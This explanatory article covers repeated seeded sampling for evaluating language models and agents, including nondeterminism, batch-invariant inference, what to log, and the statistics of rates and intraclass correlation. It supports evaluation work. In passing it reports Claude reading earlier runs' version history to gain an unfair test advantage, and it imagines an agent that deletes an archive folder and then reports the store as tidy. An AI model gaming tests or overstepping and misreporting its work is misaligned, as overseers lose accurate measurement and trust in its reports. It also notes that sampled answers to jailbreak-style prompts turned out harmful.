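# Repeated seeded sampling of language model behaviour

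## What repeated sampling measures

Repeated sampling is a way of testing a language model in which evaluators give the model the same input many times, keep every answer, and study how the answers differ. Some researchers call it multi-run evaluation or resampling. A model that receives the same question twice may act differently the second time, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model generally does. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistics, traces the variation to the way software picks words, to hardware, to the environment a model acts in, and to the scoring procedure. Evaluators have often ignored this variation when scoring models. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asked for comments on a first draft of guidance and described consistent practices as "only beginning to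 emerge".

### From probabilities to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. An agent, which is a model connected to tools, works the same way, because a command to move a file is also a string of tokens.

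Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw spreads beyond the most probable token. If token *i* has score $x_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, "move" with a score of 2 and "delete" with a score of 1. It draws "delete" about 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5 and 38% at 2. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always taking the top token, although Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that a little variation remains even there. Many services also offer top-p, which discards the least probable tokens before the draw. Evaluators cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that sets temperature to a non-default value.

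Small differences between runs grow as the text gets longer. Once a run has sampled "delete" instead of "move", the model computes every later probability from a text that contains "delete", so two runs that began alike can end very differently. Even if the most likely token has a 90% probability at each of ten steps, only about 35% of runs will sample it at all ten.

The random draws come from a random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence and so, in principle, the same tokens, though Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to reproduce them. Evaluators can use a different seed for each run to get varied answers, and record the seeds to identify each answer later. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), for example, ran each prompt under five seeds at every temperature tested.

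Two other uses of the word "seed" cause confusion. Developers set a seed before training, which determines things such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Changing that seed produces a different model, whereas changing a sampling seed produces another answer from the same model. A "seed prompt" is a starting text from which a person or program writes further test inputs, and it has no connection with random numbers. A study with fifty seed prompts may well have run each resulting input only once.

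A run is one complete answer or agent episode, drawn from a distribution. *PosteriorBench* (2026) uses *p* for the distribution over transcripts that a model produces under fixed conditions, and *S* for the event that a transcript shows some behaviour. Evaluators want to know the probability of *S* under *p*, which is the behaviour's rate. One run estimates this rate very badly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the failure rate observed for one prompt after one run can only be 0 or 1, whatever the true rate is.

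For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with models. One complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. Before programmatic access existed, a second had recruited her husband and a graduate student to type in prompts hundreds of times so that uncommon answers would show up.

### The procedure

Repeated sampling starts with fixing the input and settings, including the prompt's wording, any standing instructions, the tools and files an agent can reach, the model version and the temperature. If one of these changes partway through, the runs come from two distributions, and a count over all of them does not describe either one.

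Next, the evaluators run the input many times, each time from a clean state. For a chat model, this means a new session with no earlier conversation in it. An agent also needs its files, databases and caches restored. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Shared state can also make many runs fail together for one reason, such as a shortage of memory. The evaluators should also confirm that each answer is a fresh computation and not a copy of one stored output, as the researchers did in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) before they computed any failure rate.

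Each run then gets an outcome label from a set of categories chosen for the question, such as "refuse", "partly comply" and "comply". The judge, which assigns the label, can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Labels are necessary because raw text almost never repeats. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) ran each prompt ten times, extracted the final answer from each run, and treated two runs as the same when their answers matched, even if the wording differed. It left a sample unlabelled if fewer than five runs yielded an extractable answer.

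For agents, the judge has to check more than what the agent writes. If an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic's guide recommends checking whether the reservation exists in the database. (In the guide, a run is a "trial", a judge is a "grader", and the "outcome" is the final state of the environment.) Judges also make mistakes. *The Instability of Safety* reports that the label on one model's responses, Qwen 2.5's, changed between seeds on 81 prompts at temperature 0, and attributes at least nine of those changes to the judge alone.

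If a label appears $n_i$ times in $N$ runs, its estimated rate is $n_i/N$, with an uncertainty that shrinks as $N$ grows. As a last step, evaluators read the runs that look unusual from start to finish to find out whether the model made an error or the judge rejected a valid solution. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

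### A worked case: the best album ever

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, apply this procedure to a question with no correct answer. They work in risk modelling at Spanish financial firms and are interested in whether a bank could monitor a language model the way it monitors its other models. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to name the best music album ever, giving only the band and title. They ran the question 50 times at each of three temperatures, using a new client with no previous context for every run, and took the album as the label.

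| Temperature | *The Dark Side of the Moon* | *Abbey Road* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 1.3 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| 2.0 | 41 of 50 (82%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

No third album appeared. Raising the temperature seems to move some answers from the most common album to the other, but the shift is only four runs in fifty and could be due to chance. To check how reliable samples of this size are, Garcia-Lorite and Merino collected 300 runs at temperature 2.0. Again there were only two albums, and the entropy they report (a measure of how evenly the answers spread) corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20.

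The answers varied more when the model was first told "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon". Fifty runs at the same temperature produced seven albums, and 300 runs produced eleven. Fifty runs were enough to find the most common answer in both conditions, but too few to find all the uncommon ones.

The 82% is an estimate only for that sentence, sent to that model in that way, not a measure of the model's opinion of Pink Floyd. When the two researchers asked the same question without demanding a single title, the model gave ranked lists with *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* first and *The Dark Side of the Moon* generally around third or fourth. The results also depended on whether the dislike and the question were sent together. When the dislike was stated in a message before the question, the unwanted album still came up in 4% of runs at the two higher temperatures, but when both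 were in one message, it never came up in 300 runs at temperature 2.0.

Here too, the measured variation depended on the labels. In a variant that asked for an answer of exactly 20 words, the 50 runs at temperature 0.8 produced 23 different texts, all naming the same album, so an evaluator would find variation by counting texts but none by counting albums. Garcia-Lorite and Merino assigned their labels by hand and treat the assignment itself as needing validation. They also concede that nobody can verify that runs through a closed commercial service are independent. They report no seeds, so another team could repeat the experiment but could not try to regenerate a particular run.

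### Four patterns in a set of runs

Album titles are simple to compare, but an agent's run may contain hundreds of steps. A reader of many such runs looks for choices that never change, corrections that recur, runs that differ from the rest, and movement toward a limit. To illustrate all four, suppose a company asks an agent to sort a shared store of 4,000 files into project folders and delete duplicates. The agent must leave the contracts folder alone and must ask before it deletes more than 50 files. Evaluators run the agent 100 times, restoring the store to the same state before each run.

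**Invariant choices.** In all 100 runs the agent leaves the contracts folder untouched. A choice that is the same in every observed run is called invariant, and it may indicate a firm disposition to follow the instruction. It does not establish certainty, since a behaviour with a true rate of 1% would be absent from 100 runs more than a third of the time. More mundane explanations should be checked first. The folder may have been read-only, the service may have returned stored answers, or the label may be too coarse to register a difference. A broken test can also produce uniform failure, and Anthropic's guide treats a 0% pass rate over many attempts as most often a sign of a faulty task.

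Some features really do recur across samples, but because of the model's own tendencies more than the task. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for short biographies of a made-up historical figure, most of the characters were named Elara, though nothing in the request called for that name.

**Repeated corrections.** A repeated correction is a self-correction that recurs across runs, or a return to the same idea after evaluators have removed it. In 34 runs, the agent marks "budget_final" as a duplicate, opens it, finds figures that the other copy lacks, and removes the mark. This might indicate that the agent's first guesses, made from file names, are unreliable and that its later check prevents damage. If so, shortening the check to save money could be harmful.

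The prompt can produce the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to, and Anthropic advises developers to delete old self-check instructions because they cause excessive verification. The order of requests in a prompt may matter too. In a second task, Garcia-Lorite and Merino had the model classify a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income, under rules that made this a medium risk. In one version of the prompt, the model had to give the classification first and the explanation on the next line. It sometimes began with "High risk", worked through the arithmetic, and corrected itself to medium. A plausible reason is that it had to commit to a label before writing out the calculation. Every run of that prompt is correct if the judge reads the whole answer, but some are wrong if it reads only the first line.

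**Outliers.** An outlier is a run whose behaviour differs in kind or severity from nearly all the others under the same conditions. For example, one run deletes the entire archive folder and reports that the store is tidy. The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed regarded outliers as rare but disproportionately important for safety. They matter because even a behaviour with a rate of 1% would occur about 100 times in 10,000 jobs.

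Before treating the run as evidence about the model, the evaluators should check whether it took place under the same conditions as the others. The disk may have been full in that run but not in the other 99. Anthropic measured the effect of such differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A judge's error can also make an ordinary run look like an outlier, which is another reason to read the transcript.

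**Drift toward a limit.** In a dozen runs the agent deletes exact copies, then near-copies, then old drafts with no copies, and stops at 49 files. A limit is a stated rule, scope or threshold that the model should not cross, and drift is movement toward it over the successive steps of a run. The forty-ninth deletion is a near-limit action, meaning that it stays inside the limit but close to it on a stated scale, here the number of files. Drift might indicate that each liberal decision makes the next more probable, because the model computes its next step from a record that includes the earlier ones. Anthropic's guide states in general terms that agents' mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns.

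The task alone could produce the same curve. A count of deleted files can only go up, so any run that is long enough approaches 50. An agent that deletes the obvious duplicates first will also have only doubtful cases left at the end, so it will look bolder even if its standard hasn't changed. To separate these explanations, the evaluators could score how defensible each deletion is instead of tracking the total, and present the doubtful files early in some runs.

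## What a recorded seed fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose the evaluators want to regenerate the run in which the file-sorting agent deleted the archive folder. They recorded the seed, so they can repeat the random draws. They may still get a different run, because the seed does not affect the probabilities the model computes, and those can change slightly between requests.

### Why the same request can give different text

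To pick a token, the software in effect divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then takes the token whose share contains the next random number. In the earlier choice between "move" and "delete" at a temperature of 1, if "move" has a probability of 0.7311 and the random number is 0.7310, the software picks "move". If the model computes 0.7309 the next time, the same random number gives "delete". At temperature 0 the software uses no random number, so the seed has no effect, but a tiny change in the model's computed values can still decide which of two nearly tied tokens is picked.

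These tiny changes come from rounding. Computers do most of a model's arithmetic in floating-point format, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a Python example in which (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) comes to 0.1. The article also reports shuffling a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and getting 102 different sums.

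A language model computes every score from very long sums, so the order of addition matters. Thinking Machines Lab considers it mostly wrong to blame varying results on the unpredictable order in which the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work, though this is a common explanation. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time, and the programs that compute a model's output almost never add numbers in the order in which cores finish.

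The order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum into pieces, gives them to several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes how the numbers are grouped and therefore how they are rounded. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at the time, which an evaluator can neither see nor control. The server would give the same output for the same complete set of requests, but a single user sends only one of them. LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving engine SGLang, gives the same explanation in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

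Most rounding differences disappear before they reach the text. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made minute changes to the inputs of two open models and found that most had no effect on the model's final internal state, while a few grew rapidly in the early layers. They also constructed a near tie between the two likeliest tokens after "The capital of France is" and shifted the input in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The likeliest token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points. That prompt normally has a clear winner, but an answer of a thousand tokens will include some close choices, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

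### Making the computation exact

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. It rewrote the three operations in a model that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). In attention, for instance, standard software might split 1,000 stored entries into four pieces of 250 to keep four cores busy, and use a different number of pieces under a different load. The rewritten version fixes the piece size at 256, so the same entries are split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however busy the server is.

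To test this, the researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. With standard software they got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a much smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after the researchers improved the attention step.

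The overhead has since fallen. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 34% in SGLang. According to *LLM-42* (2026), both SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open engine, have adopted batch-invariant computation. *LLM-42* proposes a method with less overhead, in which the engine generates tokens in the fast, variable way while a verifier periodically recomputes the most recent ones under fixed conditions. If the results differ, the engine discards the wrong tokens and continues from the last correct one. Only requests that need determinism have to be checked.

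The Feynman test used temperature 0, so it involved no seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats seeding and batch-invariant serving as separate remedies, the first for random draws and the second for numerical differences. An evaluator who wants to replay runs at a temperature above 0 needs both. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or library version may round differently, so the evaluator should also keep the same hardware and software versions.

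### How much the text and the answers vary

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) had measured the effect before this explanation appeared. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, they ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between a model's best and worst runs. On logic puzzles with a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but wrote identical text in all ten for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer in all ten runs for half the questions and wrote identical text for none. Longer outputs were less stable, as expected if each extra token is another chance to diverge.

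Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because they accessed the models through commercial services. They suspected the methods that providers use to serve many customers efficiently. As evidence, they reported that the smallest of the five models, Llama-3-8B, gave the same output every time when they ran it on their own GPUs without such methods.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 produced between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment. The versions differed in details such as variable names and comments, and all of them were correct. Later experiments on refusals and coding agents have found differences at temperature 0 that do affect the outcome.

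*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs, models and batch sizes. Numerical variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. It could change the text at temperatures above 0 as well as at 0. The variation was similar in size across models, which suggests that models whose answers change more often probably have more close choices between tokens or write longer answers.

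### Should evaluators insist on identical output?

The word "reproducible" can mean several things here. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish three goals:

- **Bitwise determinism:** the same input gives exactly the same output, down to the last bit, whatever the load on the server.
- **Distributional reproducibility:** individual runs may differ, but the rate of each behaviour stays the same across seeds, hardware and batches.
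- **Semantic stability:** the wording may differ, but the meaning or the result of the task stays the same.

In the experiment described earlier, the 23 texts were worded differently but semantically stable, because they all named the same album. A deterministic system can also mislead an evaluator if the one answer it always gives is harmless but many of the answers it could have given are not.

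Joshi and colleagues argue against enforcing determinism mainly because an evaluator who looks at one fixed answer per prompt learns almost nothing about the other answers the model could give. They tested models on prompts designed to get around safety training. Many of the models almost never complied when the software always took the most likely token, but when the researchers sampled 16 or 32 answers per prompt, they found at least one harmful answer for 10–30% of prompts. In one case, the answer built from the most likely tokens was safe, but three of the 16 sampled answers were harmful. Users of a real service see sampled answers, so a safety test that never samples could approve a model that regularly does harm. Determinism may also help attackers, since a prompt that works once will then work every time.

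This is a strong argument against judging a model by one answer, but not against exact computation. In their experiments, Joshi and colleagues use "deterministic" to mean always taking the top token, and their definition of bitwise determinism excludes sampling altogether. Batch-invariant software allows sampling. An evaluator can run it at temperature 1 with 100 different seeds, get 100 different runs, and regenerate any of them later. The comparison is also uneven, because 16 answers give a model more chances to produce something harmful than one answer does.

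The remaining objection is the added run time. If each run takes 34% longer, only about 75 runs fit in the time that 100 would have taken. An evaluator who only wants to estimate a rate would probably do better with the extra runs, since rounding changes the probabilities very little and more runs directly reduce the uncertainty.

Exact replay is more useful when a particular run matters. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, investigators might need tens of thousands of new runs to see it again. With exact replay they can regenerate it and record data that wasn't saved the first time, such as the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose. Replay also makes it easier to test a change to the software. If the output was identical every time before the change, any difference afterwards must come from the change. When outputs vary between runs anyway, the tester needs many runs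 from before and after the change to detect its effect. Thinking Machines Lab adds that people who accept small numerical differences as normal may overlook real bugs.

The company's example comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on its own outputs. When the software generating the outputs and the software doing the training computed slightly different probabilities, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Making the two match exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction. Joshi and colleagues accept most of this. They call exact replay essential for regression testing, for forensic and scientific audits and for some kinds of reinforcement learning, and object only to making it the default.

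Repeated sampling mainly requires a stable distribution. Exact replay is useful mostly for investigating outliers, and even then a saved transcript is enough for an evaluator who only wants to read what happened.

### Which services accept a seed

Several large providers accept a seed, but none of those described below guarantees identical output. OpenAI introduced the setting in November 2023 (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023), and its reference page, *Create chat completion*, still labelled it a beta feature in May 2026. The company offers a "best effort" and states that determinism is not guaranteed. It returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration of its servers. If the code changes between two runs, the evaluator knows that the outputs may differ for that reason. If the code stays the same, the evaluator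 presumably still does not know which batch each request was processed in.

The page covers Chat Completions, an older interface, and OpenAI recommends the newer Responses interface for new projects. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that Responses has no seed setting. The user also says the setting is deprecated in Chat Completions, which doesn't match the label on the reference page. Forum posts are weak evidence, so anyone planning a study should check the current documentation.

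Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, makes the same best-effort offer and warns that output is generally less deterministic when the request allows a longer answer. In *Use the seed parameter in OCI Generative AI* (2025), Oracle announced a best-effort seed for the Llama and Cohere models it hosts, and Google Cloud also describes its seed as best effort. *Separating Engineering Reasoning from DEXPI Serialization in LLM-Based Greenfield Surface-Process Design* (2026) used a seed for a Qwen model on Alibaba's service but describes it as a control and "not a guarantee". Evaluators who need exact replay are therefore better off running an open model on their own machines with a deterministic engine.

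### What to record for each run

The seed is only one of the things that an evaluator needs in order to repeat or interpret a run.

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Seed, and what it controls | Repeating the random draws |
| Model version, both requested and served | Keeping runs of different models out of the same count |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions and tool descriptions | Sending the same input again, or changing one phrase to test its effect |
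| Settings, both requested and applied | Comparing runs made at the same temperature and length limit |
| Engine version, hardware and any system fingerprint | Exact replay on one's own machines, and noticing when a provider changes its servers |
| Every tool result, in order | Replaying an agent's run without live tools, or restarting it from a saved point |
| Starting state of the environment, such as files, databases, date and memory | Starting new runs from the same place, and checking whether an outlier faced unusual conditions |
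| Complete output | Reading the run again, or giving it a new outcome label with a better judge |

Tool results and the state of the environment can change the outcome of a rerun even if the model's computation is reproduced exactly. An agent that searches the web, for example, may get a different page the next day.

Evaluators should record what the seed controlled because studies use seeds for different purposes. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), each of the 30 runs per condition had a fixed seed, but the seed determined only which test items the model received and in what order. The researchers didn't seed the model's sampling, so another team could reproduce the sequence of test items but not the model's answers.

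The settings a service applies may also differ from those an evaluator requests. The test software in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) requested temperature 0 from every model, but GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject the setting, so those two ran at their providers' defaults. Evaluators can see a rejection, but services don't always reject unsupported settings. For *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an economist used the intermediary OpenRouter to send GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5, which the model doesn't support, and received a normal answer with no error. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model warns that setting the temperature has no effect and causes no error. A record that lists only "temperature 0" could therefore describe runs at another temperature.

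Model versions change in the same way. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) planned to test each provider's leading model, and OpenAI replaced its leading model on the day of the runs. The study saved the version that the provider reported for every output, which identified the exact model that produced it. Providers also withdraw models. When *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) repeated its physics test at a different temperature, Google had already retired one of the two Gemini models used in the first test. The study ran that model's successor instead, so the version and the temperature changed together and their effects couldn't be separated. A seed can't reproduce a run once the provider has withdrawn the model, and the saved outputs are then the only evidence of how the model behaved.

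## What a given number of runs can show

With a set of comparable runs, evaluators can count how often a behaviour occurs and work out the range of true rates consistent with that count. In the file-sorting example, the agent corrected itself about "budget_final" in 34 of 100 runs, deleted the archive folder in one, and never touched the contracts folder.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose a behaviour has a true rate $p$, and each run shows it or not independently of the others. The number of runs $X$ that show it, out of $N$, then follows the binomial distribution:

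$$P(X = x) = \binom{N}{x} p^x (1-p)^{N-x}$$

The observed rate, $X/N$, equals $p$ on average. Its typical distance from $p$, the standard error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Because $N$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed rate standing in for $p$. For 34 in 100 it runs from 25% to 43%, which is reasonable. For 1 in 100 it runs from −1% to 3%, and for 0 in 100 it has no width at all, as if the evaluators had proved the behaviour impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals of this kind suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but give inadequate estimates of uncertainty on small, specialised ones. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval for large samples.)

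The Wilson interval works better for small counts. It includes every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and computes the standard error from the candidate. With $\hat p = X/N$ and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

For 34 in 100 this gives 25% to 44%, almost the same as before. For the single deleted archive it gives 0.2% to 5.4%, so the company could expect anything from 2 to 54 such deletions in 1,000 jobs. A hundred runs can't narrow that range much.

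### When a behaviour never appears

If a behaviour has rate $p$, the probability that $N$ independent runs all lack it is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than 5% of such experiments would end with no events. This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability would depend on how plausible each rate was before the experiment.

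| Runs | Highest rate that fits zero events | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is approximately $3/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs. The last column is $1 - 0.99^N$.

The same bound applies when every run gives the same choice, with "any other choice" as the event. An agent that makes the same choice in 20 out of 20 runs could still choose differently up to about 14% of the time. With five runs the bound is about 45%, so a model that refuses a prompt under all five seeds may still answer it in nearly half of all runs. For the untouched contracts folder, the bound is 3%, or about 30 jobs in 1,000. In the album experiment, 300 runs at the highest temperature produced only two albums, so all other albums together probably had a rate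 below about 1%.

These figures assume that the evaluators chose the behaviour before looking at the runs. Suppose they instead search 20 transcripts for anything that never changes, and check 200 features, each of which varies in 14% of runs. Each feature has about a 5% chance of looking invariant, so they should expect to wrongly identify around ten as invariant. Most of those would vary in a fresh set of runs.

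Errors by the judge also loosen the bound. If the judge misses one event in five, zero recorded events in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

### Measuring how much the outcomes vary

When runs have more than two possible labels, evaluators need ways to describe the whole set of runs. Suppose they test the agent on one item that may be a duplicate, with 20 runs under each of two wordings of the instructions. The correct action is to ask the user.

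| Action | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 14 | 14 |
| Keep both copies | 4 | 2 |
| Delete one copy | 2 | 4 |

The majority share is the fraction of runs with the most common label, here 14/20, or 70%, for both wordings. It does not depend on how the other runs are divided.

Entropy takes every label into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For wording A, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if every run gave the same label and 1.58 if the three labels were equally common. Small samples tend to give too low a value because they miss rare labels. In the album experiment, 50 runs produced seven albums and 300 produced eleven.

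Wording B has the same entropy as wording A, although the agent deletes a file twice as often under it. Entropy depends on how evenly the runs are spread, whichever labels they have. Total variation distance compares two distributions label by label:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here the distance is ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the runs in one set would have to change label to match the other. This is weak evidence that the wording matters, because two samples of 20 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.15 on average.

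Two further measures describe results over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an input has a known success rate $\theta$, they are $1-(1-\theta)^k$ and $\theta^k$. When the rate is unknown, counting groups of runs gives unbiased estimates, provided there are at least $k$ runs. With 14 successes in 20 runs, there are 1,140 ways to pick three runs, of which 364 contain only successes and 20 contain only failures. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 364/1,140, or 31.9%, and that of pass@3 is 1,120/1,140, or 98.2%. Putting the observed rate of 0.7 into the formulas instead gives 34.3% for pass^3 and 97.3% for pass@3. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that this substitution makes pass^k too high on average. It also makes pass@k too low.

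The relevant measure depends on how people will use the model. A programmer who can test ten attempts and keep one that works cares about pass@k. A company that lets an agent sort files every night cares about pass^k, and under wording A the agent would ask correctly three nights in a row only about a third of the time. For a harmful action, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one occurrence in $k$ runs, because a single occurrence is a failure.

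### Variation within and between inputs

A test usually contains many inputs, with different success rates. If $\theta_i$ is the rate on input $i$, the variance of a single run on a randomly chosen input splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i)}_{\sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}_{\sigma_w^2}$$

The between-input variance, $\sigma_b^2$, arises because some inputs are harder than others. The within-input variance, $\sigma_w^2$, arises because runs of the same input differ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-input share of the total:

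$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

It is also the correlation between the results of two runs of the same input. Three tests with the same average success rate of 50% can have very different values:

| Success rates | Between | Within | ICC | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every input | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 90% on half the inputs, 10% on the rest | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 36.5% |
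| 100% on half the inputs, 0% on the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The average alone does not distinguish these three cases. In the first, a single run predicts the next run of the same input no better than a coin toss. In the last, one run per input is enough to show how the model behaves on those inputs.

### More runs or more inputs?

Suppose evaluators run $n$ inputs $T$ times each. The average result on one input has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/T$, because extra runs average out only the within-input part. Averaging over $n$ independently chosen inputs divides the whole expression by $n$:

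$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

For a fixed total of $nT$ runs, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as $n$ grows, so it is best to use as many different inputs as possible. Extra runs on the same inputs cannot reduce the variance below $\sigma_b^2/n$. If the ICC is above one half, doubling the number of inputs and running each once reduces the variance more than any number of extra runs on the original inputs.

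*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, compares two ways to divide 400 runs when the between-input variance is five times the within-input variance. Using 100 inputs with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten inputs with 40 runs each. They call the five-to-one ratio typical, but it implies an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.83, higher than any they measured. At the lowest ICC they measured, 0.30, the standard error would still be about 61% lower.

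One of their results also shows how ignoring the ICC understates uncertainty. They ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 26 hard questions, 1,664 runs in all, and it answered correctly 44% of the time. Treating all the runs as independent would give a margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way. The interval they report, which allows for the small number of questions, is 28% to 60%, or 16 points either way.

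The advice changes if new inputs are expensive to write and check. If creating an input costs $c$ times as much as one run, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about

$$T = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs per input. When an input costs as much as 20 runs and the ICC is 0.5, this comes to four or five runs. It also changes if the question is about a particular input. To find out how often the agent deletes the archive folder in this store of files, evaluators need more runs with this store, and other stores will not help. The same is true of searching for flips, which a single run per input can never reveal.

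### How many runs the correlation needs

To plan a test this way, evaluators need an estimate of the ICC, which itself takes repeated runs. Mustahsan and colleagues, who work at the search company You.com, studied this with GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. They ran most agents 64 times per question in October 2025 and then computed the ICC from smaller numbers of runs. On the easiest and hardest levels of GAIA they found:

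| Runs per question | Level 1, GPT-4o | Level 1, GPT-5 | Level 3, GPT-4o | Level 3, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.797 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.341 | 0.636 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.776 | 0.313 | 0.631 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.774 | 0.304 | 0.629 |

They conclude that the value settles after 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

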